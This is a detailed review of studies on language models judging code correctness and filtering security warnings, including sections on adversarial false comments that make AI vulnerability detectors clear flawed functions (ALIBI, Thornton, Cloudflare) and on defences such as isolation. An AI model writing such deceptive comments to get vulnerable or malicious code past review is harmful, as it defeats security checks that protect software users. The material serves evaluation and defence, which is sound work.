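Comments can misdescribe a function too. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025, later published in the Findings of EACL 2026), Moon, Hwang and colleagues compared several kinds of misleading text and irrelevant code. They asked models whether a program correctly solved a stated task, then changed the program without affecting its behaviour and asked again.

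The programs were answers to beginners' programming contests in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language, the researchers took one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 200 problems, then removed the existing comments from the resulting 2,000 programs. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all of which explained their reasoning before giving a verdict.

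The table shows how far each change moved the models' accuracy, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the six models and five languages, calculated from the published scores.

| Bias type | Change to the program | Accuracy on correct code | Accuracy on incorrect code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared correctness | The comment "correct code" | +17.0 | −15.5 |
| Authority | A comment crediting an expert | 0.0 | −0.4 |
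| Reverse authority | A comment crediting a beginner | −6.7 | +4.4 |
| Misleading task | Comments that wrongly describe the code | −21.2 | +9.5 |
| Variable change | Random 24-letter variable names | +1.9 | −4.9 |
| Illusory complexity | One unused function | −1.4 | −1.4 |

The last column matters most to an auditor, because a drop there means the judges accepted more faulty code as correct. The two-word label had by far the largest effect, lowering accuracy on incorrect code by about 11 points for GPT-4o, 17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 for the larger Llama model. Accuracy on correct code rose by a similar amount, so the label made the judges more lenient but no better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

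The misleading task comments are the closest equivalent to a false function name. For each program, another model wrote two or three comments that misdescribed its behaviour using words from the real task. A judge that relied on them would conclude that the program solved the wrong problem, which explains why the comments most affected judgments of correct programs. In one example, a program correctly calculated how long a group would need to travel between six cities. The judge accepted it at first, but after the researchers added a false comment, the judge repeated the false description in its reasoning and rejected the program.

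The judge's better accuracy on incorrect code with these comments doesn't show that it read the code more closely, since it also became more likely to call correct programs incorrect. The direction of the effect also depends on what the judge is looking for. In a security review, a false description could make a dangerous function sound harmless, but Moon and colleagues did not test this.

Moon and colleagues used random variable names, not misleading ones, so their result does not show that a false name outweighed the code. It is still surprising that the judges became slightly more likely to approve programs when the names lost their meaning. In further tests with Gemini on Python code, this effect appeared with names of two or more letters and grew with the length of the names. Moon and colleagues suggest that models may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility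 is that meaningless names make faults harder to find, and a judge that finds no fault approves the program. One of their examples fits this second explanation, because the renaming led to faulty reasoning. In their examples with the "correct code" label and the expert comment, by contrast, the reasoning was sound and only the final verdict was wrong.

Small amounts of unused code had no clear effect, but adding eight unused functions to each Python program lowered Gemini's accuracy on incorrect code from 63.5% to 46.7%.

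A larger model was not always safer. The misleading descriptions moved GPT-4o's accuracy by an average of 20.8 points, compared with 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini.

Moon and colleagues tried one remedy, again with Gemini on Python. They had the model write test cases from the task description and then reason through the program with each one, without running it. The accuracy lost on correct code because of misleading descriptions shrank from about 11 points to 3, and the accuracy lost on incorrect code because of the "correct code" label shrank from about 12 to 7. But the model also became worse at judging unaltered programs. Its average accuracy on them fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and it rejected many more correct ones.

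These figures don't measure how often models miss vulnerabilities, because contest programs are short and a wrong answer in a contest is not a vulnerability. The models used as judges are also old, but *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 models as judges of code, including models that reason before answering, and found all of them sensitive to changes such as renamed variables and misleading comments.

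### When the definition is missing

There is much less evidence about functions whose bodies the model cannot see. Shen and colleagues studied these functions by giving each one a neutral second name at the top of the code and using that name everywhere else. The real name was still visible once, but not where the program used the function.

The extra lines themselves can confuse a model. Even with the original names, adding similar but useless lines lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 14 percentage points. The fair baseline is therefore code with both placeholder names and these useless lines. Compared with that baseline, moving the outside names lowered the models' accuracy at matching code to descriptions by another 2 to 4 points.

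Models therefore seem to use the names of functions they can't inspect. A sensible reader would do the same, and the experiment gives no reason to call it a bias. The original names were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to false ones.

Sometimes a function's definition is available but easy to overlook. Ullah and colleagues built nine cases in which a program redefined the name of a safe library function so that it called an unsafe one. A reviewer who knows the library may see no reason to check the definition.

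Researchers could separate the two situations by asking a model to review `average` twice, first alone and then with the body of `is_positive`. A good reviewer would first say that the division is safe only if `is_positive` rejects zero, then report the crash once it saw the body. A model that called the function safe both times would have trusted the name despite seeing the code. If the model instead changed its verdict, it would only have needed the missing definition, which a review tool could find and supply.

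## A guard that looked sufficient: a missed Android kernel bug

Reviewers can also misjudge code that wasn't written to mislead them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) opens with a bug in an Android audio driver, the part of the kernel that controls the sound hardware. A static analyser had flagged the code, but human reviewers and an LLM-based filter both overlooked the bug. The driver contained a real guard, but it wasn't enough to prevent the bug.

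A simplified version looks like this:

```c
int items[16];

/* value[] comes from the user and holds 64-bit longs */
if (value[0] > 16)
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value[0];              /* n is a 32-bit int */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = value[i];
```

The array `items` has 16 elements, numbered 0 to 15. The guard rejects any count above 16 but sets no lower limit, and the count changes type after the check. Every write still seems to land inside the array, because the upper limit is 16 and the loop stops before it reaches `n`.

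### How a negative number becomes 17

As a smaller example, suppose a program copies an 8-bit number, which ranges from −128 to 127, into a 4-bit number, which ranges from −8 to 7. The computer stores −11 in 8 bits as 1111 0101. The copy keeps only the last four bits, 0101, so −11 becomes 5.

Now suppose the array has four places and the guard rejects any count above 4. A count of −11 passes the guard and then becomes 5, so the loop runs one place past the end of the array. Both types can hold negative numbers, so the overrun comes from the lost bits, not from conversion to an unsigned type.

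The driver does the same thing when it cuts a 64-bit count to 32 bits. A count of −4,294,967,279 passes the guard and becomes 17. Other negative counts become other positive numbers, so an attacker can choose how far the loop runs.

Ahire's 2021 patch, *asoc*, fixed the bug by making the guard reject negative counts as well. An earlier patch by Pandey, also titled *asoc*, seems to have created the problem. Before that patch, the driver copied the count into the `int` and then checked the `int`, which would have caught the 17. Pandey's patch was meant to prevent access outside the array, but it moved the check before the copy, an order that looks at least as careful as the old one.

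The real driver function has no comment giving the type of the count, which is declared in ALSA, the Linux kernel's audio framework. A reader who looks only at these few lines can easily take the count for an ordinary `int`, for which the guard would be sufficient.

### Why dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one

Static analysers produce so many false alarms that developers now use language models to filter them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 warnings about advertising software at Tencent, a large Chinese technology company. About three quarters were false, and developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each one. A system that combined a language model with static analysis removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, and kept most of the real bugs.

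Filters also improve when the model can explore the whole project. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on recent warnings about C and C++ code. It recognised 36% of the false alarms when it answered directly and 95.5% when it worked as an agent that could open other files. But they warn that aggressive filtering can suppress real vulnerabilities.

A model filtering warnings can confirm a bug by finding one input that triggers it, such as −4,294,967,279 for the audio driver, but to dismiss a warning it has to rule out every such input. A plausible explanation can suggest an input to try, but it can't prove that no input triggers the bug.

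Wrong dismissals are also hard to count. In the study at Tencent, two rounds of human review determined the correct answers. If the reviewers and the model had trusted the same inadequate guard, the study would have counted a missed bug as a correct dismissal.

### Teaching a model to question a check

The simplest filter gives a model the warning and the code and asks whether the bug is real. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, tried this in 2025 on 120 warnings about Linux sound drivers, 22 of which were real bugs. OpenAI's o3-mini dismissed 18 of the 22. The researchers noticed that models tended to call code safe once they saw a check, without working out whether the check was effective. Their simplified example works like this function:

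```c
int limit_count(int strict, int count) {
    if (strict && count > MAX_ITEMS)
        return MAX_ITEMS;
    return count;
}
```

This function limits `count` only when `strict` is not zero, so a model that considers only the comparison with `MAX_ITEMS` will miss the bypass.

The researchers built a filter called BugLens, which splits the question into steps. The model first ignores all checks and assumes an attacker can give the suspicious variable any value its type allows. If no memory error or crash could follow, BugLens dismisses the warning. Otherwise the model works backwards from the risky operation and collects the checks on the variable. For each path through a check, it writes down when the program takes that path and what range of values remains. It then decides whether that range still allows the bug.

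BugLens also gives the model structured guidance, with worked examples of reasoning that models had got wrong. Some examples show how to look for a path that bypasses a check. Others explain that a reader can infer something about the original input when code rejects a bad value, but not when it overwrites a copy of that value.

The table shows how many of the 22 real bugs each model missed.

| Model | Simple question | Steps without guidance | Steps with guidance |
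|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| o1 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 17 | 13 |

The guidance helped every model, but the steps seem to have hurt some of them. When Claude answered the simple question, it missed only one bug but kept 51 of the 98 false alarms. With the full system, it kept only 2 false alarms but missed 13 bugs. Li and colleagues suspect that a model becomes overconfident once it finds evidence that the data is valid. Asking a model to collect checks gives it more reasons to dismiss a warning, and the guidance only partly made up for that.

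BugLens did best with o3-mini. On 251 warnings from Suture, a static analyser for kernel code, it cut the false alarms from 227 to 9 and kept all 24 bugs that the researchers considered real. The Suture team had wrongly dismissed four of those 24 during manual inspection. In one of the four, a check appeared to make the value safe, but the program could bypass it.

### The same assumption inside a harness

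Three of the four BugLens authors later worked on EVIDENT, the system in the *Hitchhiker's Guide* paper. In EVIDENT, a static analyser determines whether to dismiss a warning, and the language model only prepares the code for analysis.

The analyser needs this help because a precise analysis of the whole kernel would take too long. It can analyse a small piece of the kernel if it is given a harness, a short program that creates the objects and inputs the piece depends on and then calls the code under analysis.

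However, a model that writes a harness can repeat the mistake that a model makes when it writes a verdict. For the audio driver, it might include this line:

```c
ucontrol->value[0] = Frama_C_interval(0, 16);
```

This restricts the count to between 0 and 16, which is reasonable for normal use of the driver. The analyser would then correctly report that the harness cannot overflow, although the real driver still can. The false assumption about the count would now be in the code instead of the model's explanation, which makes it easier to check.

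EVIDENT begins with the original warning. An ordinary program extracts the untrusted input, the risky operation, the places that input passes through and the chain of function calls. The model chooses a function in that chain as the starting point and writes code that builds the objects the function expects. It can look up definitions in the kernel source.

The model can decide how the objects connect, but it must set each number that matters with a helper called `abstract_value`, which stands for every value the number's type allows. The count in the audio driver is a `long`, so the harness covers the whole range of a `long`, even if the model didn't account for the type.

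EVIDENT then checks the harness for three kinds of error:

- The harness may narrow an input after setting it. In one case, a model gave an index its full range and then added a line that returned early if the index was too large, which removed the dangerous values. EVIDENT compares the range just after the harness sets each number with the range just before the driver code starts.
- The analysis may never reach the risky operation. One model built an object with some fields missing, and the analysis stopped at an invalid read on the way. The absence of an alarm at the flagged line then meant nothing.
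- The harness may skip part of the reported path. One model left a function pointer empty, so the driver took a fallback route and reached the flagged line without running the code that mattered.

If the harness fails a check, the model receives the error and can try again a limited number of times. If the model never produces an acceptable harness, EVIDENT keeps the warning for a person to inspect.

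The analyser, Frama-C/Eva, examines each accepted harness using ranges of values. When it can't determine a range exactly, it includes values that may never occur. It can therefore raise false alarms, but if it rules out an error, no run of the harness can produce that error. In the audio driver, the guard rejects counts above 16 but lets negative ones through, and some of these become large positive numbers. Eva can't rule out the overflow, so EVIDENT keeps the warning that people and an earlier filter had missed.

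### How many real bugs each filter lost

Li and colleagues tested EVIDENT on 200 warnings about Android kernel drivers, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were confirmed bugs. They compared it with BugLens and, for GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could search the complete kernel source. They also tried a cautious version of Codex, which they told to prioritize avoiding missed bugs and to keep a warning when in doubt. A language model makes the final decision in both BugLens and Codex.

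| Model | Filter | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Confirmed bugs dismissed (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | EVIDENT | 102 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 124 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex, cautious | 123 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | EVIDENT | 98 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BugLens | 127 | 14 |
| GLM-5.1 | EVIDENT | 94 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | BugLens | 132 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | EVIDENT | 78 | 0 |
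| GPT-5.4 mini | BugLens | 28 | 4 |

EVIDENT kept all 40 confirmed bugs with every model, though the weaker models produced more unusable harnesses, which left more false alarms for people to check. Codex lost 18 bugs despite having access to the full source. The cautious instructions reduced that to 11 with almost no increase in false alarms, so they are worth including, but losing 11 of 40 is still a lot.

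Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, because false alarms outnumber bugs by four to one. With GPT-5.5, BugLens classified 76.5% of the warnings correctly and EVIDENT 71%. A filter that dismissed all 200 warnings would be right 80% of the time.

In tests that all used GPT-5.5, a version of EVIDENT that let the model choose the input values and didn't check the harness lost nine bugs, eight of them because the model had made a range too narrow. Requiring `abstract_value` reduced the loss to one bug, and adding the harness checks reduced it to zero.

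In another version, the model received the finished harness and Eva's results and made the final decision itself. It dismissed four confirmed bugs that Eva had flagged. In three cases it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers, which is also the difficulty in the audio driver. In the fourth it judged the operation safe despite the alarm. The model also dismissed slightly fewer false alarms than Eva did, so its judgment added nothing here.

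EVIDENT lost none of the 40 bugs, but this result needs some caution. Even if the bugs were a random sample, the true loss rate could be as high as about 7%. In fact, 39 of them came from one analyser and two groups of drivers. The researchers also debugged their harness checks on the same 200 warnings, although with harnesses from a different model. The checks look only for known kinds of error, so a harness could still hide a bug in some other way.

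The results also depend on what each study labeled a bug. The BugLens study counted 24 real bugs among 251 Suture warnings, whereas the EVIDENT study counted 39 among 126. One likely reason is that the later study counted any reported error that could occur, harmful or not, and switched off the BugLens step that judges harm. Some of the 40 "bugs" may therefore be of little use to an attacker. The change in labeling also means that BugLens's perfect score in 2025 does not show that it kept every real error in those warnings.

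EVIDENT is slow, taking about ten minutes per warning with GPT-5.5 at a cost of about $0.50, and it leaves 98 of the 200 warnings for people to review. Many of the remaining false alarms come from Eva's limited precision or from simplified stand-ins for kernel functions. This is probably a good tradeoff for a security audit, because a reviewer loses only some minutes on an unnecessary warning, whereas nobody may look at a bug again if its warning is wrongly dismissed.

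### Testing what the developer took for granted

EVIDENT can only examine warnings that an analyser has already raised. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, start from the code alone. Their method, CREED, uses a language model to infer what the developer must have assumed when writing a function, then looks for ways that assumption could be wrong.

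The experienced programmers in Soloway and Ehrlich's study also treated a guard as evidence of what its author believed and used it to fill in a missing line. CREED uses the same kind of inference to raise doubts. A guard that rejects counts above 16 suggests that the developer thought only large counts were dangerous, and a reviewer can test that belief.

CREED uses a single prompt. The model first identifies what the function does, line by line and as a whole, and infers the beliefs behind each action. It then judges whether each belief is reasonable by normal security standards and determines when it would fail. Finally, it reports possible vulnerabilities, with the cause of each and the circumstances in which an attacker could exploit it.

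One example is a sign-in function that reveals through its response time whether an account exists. It returns the same error for an unknown email address and for a wrong password, and the developer evidently, and reasonably, believed this would stop attackers from finding out who has an account. But the function hashes the password only if the account exists, and hashing delays the response. None of the other methods in the study found this flaw.

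In a second example, a function cancels a payment after checking that the payment belongs to the same site as the user. Here the belief itself is unreasonable, because using the same site doesn't give someone the right to cancel another person's payment.

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 recent vulnerabilities from 45 projects in ten programming languages. A vulnerability counted as found only if the report explained the known cause. Another model compared the explanations with the public record, and the researchers checked every match by hand. All the methods used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table leaves out a fifth method, RepoAudit, which supports only a few kinds of memory error and found one vulnerability.

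| Method | Found (of 50) | Pairs right (of 50) | Findings to read per vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | 39 | 33 | 7.9 |
| Expert prompt with extended thinking | 34 | 26 | 11.3 |
| Expert prompt, step by step | 27 | 27 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial, several agents that debate | 21 | 20 | 3.3 |

CREED got 66% of the pairs right, compared with the 7 to 18% that Cichoń and Dmitruk measured, but the two figures are not comparable. CREED gets credit for a pair if it explains the known flaw in the vulnerable version and does not report that flaw in the fixed one, no matter how many other problems it reports there. It also beat the extended-thinking prompt by only five vulnerabilities, a small lead in a sample of 50.

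Each part of the method seems to contribute. Without the step that identifies actions, CREED found 30 vulnerabilities, and without either of the two tests of a belief it found 33.

The main drawback is the amount of reading, since CREED produced 310 findings for 50 functions. When the researchers inspected the first finding for each function, 37 of the 50 described a real vulnerability, including 14 that they had not been looking for. In ten of the 13 false findings, CREED had correctly described how the code could fail, but a caller or another function prevented the failure. In the other three, it overlooked a constraint in the function itself.

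CREED also has no access to rules that an application's owners never wrote down. It missed one vulnerability because it lacked the rule that users who aren't allowed to download a file shouldn't be able to share it either. The study did not include the audio driver. Given only the driver function, CREED could not have confirmed that the count was a `long`, but it might have listed a negative count as a case the guard doesn't cover.

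An auditor with 310 findings to read might use a second model to filter them. Liu and Böhme tried something similar when they replaced VulTrial's first agent with CREED and had the other agents debate CREED's findings. This reduced the findings to read per vulnerability from 7.9 to 2.8, but it also reduced the vulnerabilities found from 39 to 18.

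## Comments that claim the code is safe

In the study by Moon and colleagues, the comment "correct code" made models accept more faulty programs. Comments in real code usually give a reason too. A developer might write that the caller has already checked a pointer, or that the framework rejects bad input before it reaches this code.

Two studies tested whether false comments claiming that code is safe can hide vulnerabilities from LLM reviewers, and their results seem to conflict. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) used such comments to make four vulnerability detectors clear more than 90% of the flawed functions they had previously caught. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found no significant effect on any of eight models.

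### A pointer that is supposedly never null

A pointer holds the address of some data, and a null pointer holds no address. A program that tries to read data through a null pointer usually crashes.

The main example in *ALIBI* comes from Oniguruma, a library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. One of its functions translates part of a parsed pattern into instructions. Some patterns contain a condition with a "then" branch, and the flawed version of the function uses that branch without checking that it exists. A simplified version looks like this:

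```c
int compile_conditional(Group *group) {
    Node *branch = group->then_branch;
    return compile(branch->type);
}
```

If `then_branch` is null, the second line of the body crashes the program. All four detectors flagged the function when it had no comments. The researchers then added comments claiming that the parser, which is in another file, always creates the branch.

One detector, OpenVul, had warned that a parser error could leave a pointer null. After reading a comment that claimed the code was safe, it called the function safe and cited a formal proof that existed only in the comment. Liu and Böhme also tested VulTrial, a system of debating agents. One agent objected that the parser's guarantee might not always hold, but the agent defending the code cited the comment as proof, and the review board sided with the defender.

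### The comment trust prior

Wu and Nita-Rotaru call this weakness the "comment trust prior", after the statistical term for a belief held before seeing the evidence. The detectors seem to assume by default that comments are true, so they treat a claim about code outside their input as evidence that the code they are given is safe.

Some trust in comments is reasonable. Suppose honest developers write "the caller guarantees this" in 30% of safe functions and 3% of vulnerable ones. The comment then raises the odds that a function is safe tenfold. But if an attacker adds it to every vulnerable function, it becomes more common in vulnerable code than in safe code and should count against the function. A reviewer can't tell from the comment alone whether an honest developer or an attacker wrote it.

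A false claim is easier to reject when the reviewer can see the code it describes. If a comment describes a database query as protected against injection, but the next line pastes user input straight into the query, the reviewer only has to read that line. To reject the claim about Oniguruma's parser, the reviewer would have to read the parser. Two of the four detectors received the rest of the function's file and some code from other files, but none could open further files. The researchers told the attacking model to make claims that the detectors could not check.

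The missing null check is also a problem only if the pointer can be null. If a comment rules this out, a detector that treats the comment as true has nothing to report. A careful reviewer would answer that the function is safe only if the parser always creates the branch, but the study reduced every answer to "vulnerable" or "safe".

Models don't always notice visible contradictions either. *Measuring LLM Trust Allocation Across Conflicting Software Artifacts* (Ulfat, Sabit and Hossain, 2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Chat, on Java methods with faults introduced into either the code or its documentation. The models reported explicit contradictions between the two 50 to 91% of the time. Detection fell by 21 to 43 percentage points when the researchers changed only the code. This suggests that accurate documentation can distract a model from a fault in the code,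 although the tests were not security reviews.

### Adaptive comments against four detectors

Wu and Nita-Rotaru built 184 programming tasks from functions whose null-pointer bugs had been fixed in real commits. For each task, they had Qwen3.6-27B write a new version of the function with a null-pointer bug in it. The code had to build and pass the project's tests, if there were any. After GPT-5-mini checked that the bugs were real, 125 functions remained.

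For each function that a detector flagged, the attacking model used the detector's explanation to write comments and revise them until the verdict changed or the attempts ran out. It could use ten styles of comment and revise each one up to five times. The attack succeeded if any comment made the detector clear the function.

The researchers also tried a fixed comment stating that the pointer was not null. The table shows how often each detector cleared functions that it had flagged when they had no comments.

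| Detector | Underlying model | Flagged without comments (of 125) | Cleared, adaptive comments | Cleared, fixed comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | Qwen3-4B, specially trained | 115 | 97.4% | 10.5% |
| VulnLLM-R | Qwen2.5-7B, specially trained | 113 | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Vul-RAG | GPT-4o-mini with past CVEs to consult | 111 | 95.5% | 2.6% |
| VulTrial | GPT-4o as several debating agents | 105 | 100.0% | 17.3% |

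The adaptive attack also worked on 70 use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. The success rate was 73% against Vul-RAG and at least 95% against the others.

These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. The study tried up to 60 comments on each function and counted a single success as enough. If a detector had a random 5% chance of calling a vulnerable function safe on each attempt, it would have about a 95% chance of doing so at least once in 60 independent attempts. The study didn't test harmless comments with the same number of attempts. The detectors' verdicts do seem to vary, since VulTrial flagged 105 of the uncommented functions in the main experiment but 98 in the fixed-comment test.

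A fairer comparison gives each comment one attempt. Across the four detectors, the first version of a plain comment tailored to the detector's reasoning worked 32% of the time, compared with about 9% for the fixed comment. Chance would not easily explain that gap, so a well-chosen false reason does seem to change verdicts. The comment's style mattered less. After all the revisions, plain comments worked 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the best style, which imitated a written security analysis.

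It is also unclear whether every comment was false. The researchers relied on GPT-5-mini to confirm the bugs and don't report making the programs crash. In 115 of the 125 functions, the null value came from a source such as a data structure or another function in the project. If one of those pointers can never be null in the complete program, the comment was true and the detector was right to change its verdict.

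### Fixed comments against eight models

Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, most of them 15 to 60 lines long and each with one known vulnerability. He tested models on every program without comments and then with false comments, which claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that another system had already checked the input. The comments were fixed in advance, and he ran each model once on each version.

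In the next table, "lost" means that a model found the flaw without comments but missed it with the false ones. "Gained" means the reverse.

| Model | Found, no comments | Found, false comments | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 | 0.219 |
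| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 | 0.832 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 | 0.458 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test, which uses only the programs where the result changed. If comments had no effect, a change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The p-value is the chance, if so, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that.

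More elaborate false comments, such as detailed records of a security review, were no better at misleading the models. Thornton tried these on only 30 programs, which happened to be easier than the rest and so contained few flaws the models were likely to miss.

The paper also counts 28 "induced misses" by the commercial models under three prompts, 14 of them with the ordinary prompt. But the same models also gained 13 detections with that prompt, so most of the misses may be variation between runs. Repeating each test several times would have shown which misses the comments caused.

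### How much the studies really disagree

The two studies measure success differently. *ALIBI* counts only the detections lost when a comment is added, as a share of the functions a detector had flagged, whereas Thornton also counts the detections gained. By *ALIBI*'s measure, Thornton's false comments succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 23% of the time against DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The fixed comment in *ALIBI* succeeded 3 to 17% of the time, so the two studies' results for fixed comments are roughly similar.

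Adaptation is therefore the most likely reason the headline results differ. Thornton states that he did not model an attacker who keeps revising a comment against a known reviewer, so his result doesn't show that a frontier model would resist one.

Small samples can't explain the whole difference. With 100 programs, Thornton's test would easily have detected an effect as large as the one in *ALIBI*, but it could have missed a small one. He treats a loss of 5 percentage points as important in practice, but if a model lost five detections and gained none, the p-value would be 0.063. Even with no gains, a model would need to lose at least six detections for a significant result. The study therefore can't rule out that comments cause a model to miss one vulnerability in 20, which would matter to an auditor.

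Thornton's scoring may also have hidden some losses. He counted a flaw as detected if the model's response contained a keyword for it. Some of the false comments named the flaw to deny it, so a model that repeated the denial could have received credit. He checked 14 responses to the elaborate comments for this and found one case. The prompt also asked for a list of vulnerabilities, which makes denials less likely, so the problem is probably small.

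The detectors in *ALIBI* run on small or older models, but that may not explain the difference. Thornton's weakest model, which found only 53% of the flaws, showed no clear sign of being misled by fixed comments. Special training for security work also did not protect two of the detectors in *ALIBI*. Neither study tested adaptive comments on a frontier model.

The kind of flaw may matter more. Many of Thornton's programs contain a visibly dangerous line, such as a database query built from user input. A reviewer would normally report that line even if another system filters the input, because the filter might fail or someone might remove it. By contrast, a missing null check looks much less alarming when the pointer is never null.

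Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) tested seven unnamed models on 100 malicious scripts with planted comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. As few as 20 comments reduced one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but most of the flagship models were largely unaffected. Very large numbers of comments tended to make the models more likely to flag the code.

In Cloudflare's best-known result, models detected an average of 53.3% of malicious scripts when comments made up less than 1% of the file, compared with 67.3% when there were no comments. However, comments are most likely to make up such a small share when a file is very large, and the models found only 12 to 18% of malicious scripts over 3 MB, with or without comments. File size could therefore account for some or all of the drop. The test also used malicious programs rather than legitimate programs with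 vulnerabilities.

There is little evidence about the newest models. In *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, Evron (2026) planted a comment claiming the code was safe in code reviewed by RepoAudit, an open-source tool, running GPT-6 Astra. The tool dropped a real vulnerability in one of three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a miss is still possible with a current flagship model.

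### Distrusting comments or isolating the code

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to trust comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested this and a stricter prompt that told the model to judge the code first and change its verdict only if it found a real mistake in its reasoning. They also tried isolation, in which the detector first analyses the code without comments in a separate call, then receives that analysis together with the commented code. The table shows how often the adaptive attack succeeded against each defence.

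| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| Judge the code first, in the same call | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Isolation | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

The instructions substantially helped only Vul-RAG. The other detectors often labeled the comment untrusted, and even cited the instruction, but still accepted the claim. OpenVul and VulTrial later repeated the claim in their reasoning as an established fact. VulnLLM-R used more of its reasoning to examine whether the comment was justified, then accepted it. A model can't easily ignore an argument while evaluating whether it holds.

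Thornton's results for a sceptical prompt look better, with 4 induced misses instead of 14. But Thornton used a fixed set of comments, and the 14 misses may have been mostly noise.

VulnLLM-R was slightly harder to fool than the others even without a defence, and isolation protected it completely. Wu and Nita-Rotaru attribute its resistance to its training, which rewarded step-by-step reasoning based on visible code. To change its verdict, a comment usually had to address the model's specific explanation of where the null pointer came from, not just give a general assurance that the code was safe.

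Isolation gives a detector like this a finished analysis of the flaw before it processes any comments. VulTrial also receives this analysis, but its agents are supposed to challenge earlier conclusions, so the comment can still affect their conclusions. Vul-RAG looks up past vulnerabilities again, and what it retrieves can override the first analysis.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from other differences between the detectors. A perfect score could also mean that VulnLLM-R repeats the verdict from the first call. It would then also repeat false alarms, even when a true comment explains why the code is safe. The study didn't test the defences on safe code, so it can't show whether this happens.

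Before the detector reads anything, the last defence uses a separate model to remove comments that can't be verified from the visible code. Fewer than 3% of the deceptive comments got through and changed a verdict. This looks far better than isolation, but the test was easier because the researchers used each style's strongest comment from the earlier attack and didn't let the attacker revise it to get past the filter.

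### What is lost when comments are removed

Cloudflare recommends removing all comments before a model reviews the code, and *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tests a defence that redacts both comments and pull request text. Thornton advises against removing comments. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject removal as a general solution because earlier work found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities.

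Thornton's evidence against removing comments is weak. When he stripped them, DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% to 89%, which he attributes to the loss of helpful context. But the comments he removed were deceptive, so we can infer little from this about useful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 improved by 3 to 4 points. The tests of defences also seem to include extra runs on the 30 easier programs, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

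In his main experiment, adding accurate comments, including explicit warnings about the vulnerability, raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate by 3 points and changed the other commercial models' rates by about 1 point or less. Removing true comments therefore seems to reduce detection only slightly for these short programs, where the models already found nearly everything.

It could be much larger in real projects, where a comment may be the only record of who must hold a lock, who must release some memory, or which inputs a function can receive. Removing only the comments that can't be confirmed doesn't avoid this problem, because even a true statement about a caller can't be confirmed from one function. Most of the false findings that Liu and Böhme inspected came from missing information of this kind, so a reviewer without it is likely to raise more false alarms.

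Neither *ALIBI* nor Thornton measured false alarms. A paired evaluation of a defence would need to test the vulnerable and fixed versions of each function with true comments, with false comments and with no comments.

One possible compromise is to review the code twice, once with comments and once without, and keep every flaw found in either run. Thornton tried this and reports a detection rate of 96.1%, with twice the computation. The method keeps the benefit of comments that point to a flaw, and any flaw found without comments stays in the results even if a deceptive comment misleads the other run. False alarms from the run without comments also stay, even when a true comment would have corrected them.

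Thornton got his best result, 96.9%, by giving the model warnings from static analysers to verify, but he had chosen vulnerabilities that such tools can detect. In *ALIBI*, three static analysers found only 13 of the 125 null-pointer bugs, so for most of these bugs a model would have had no warning to verify.

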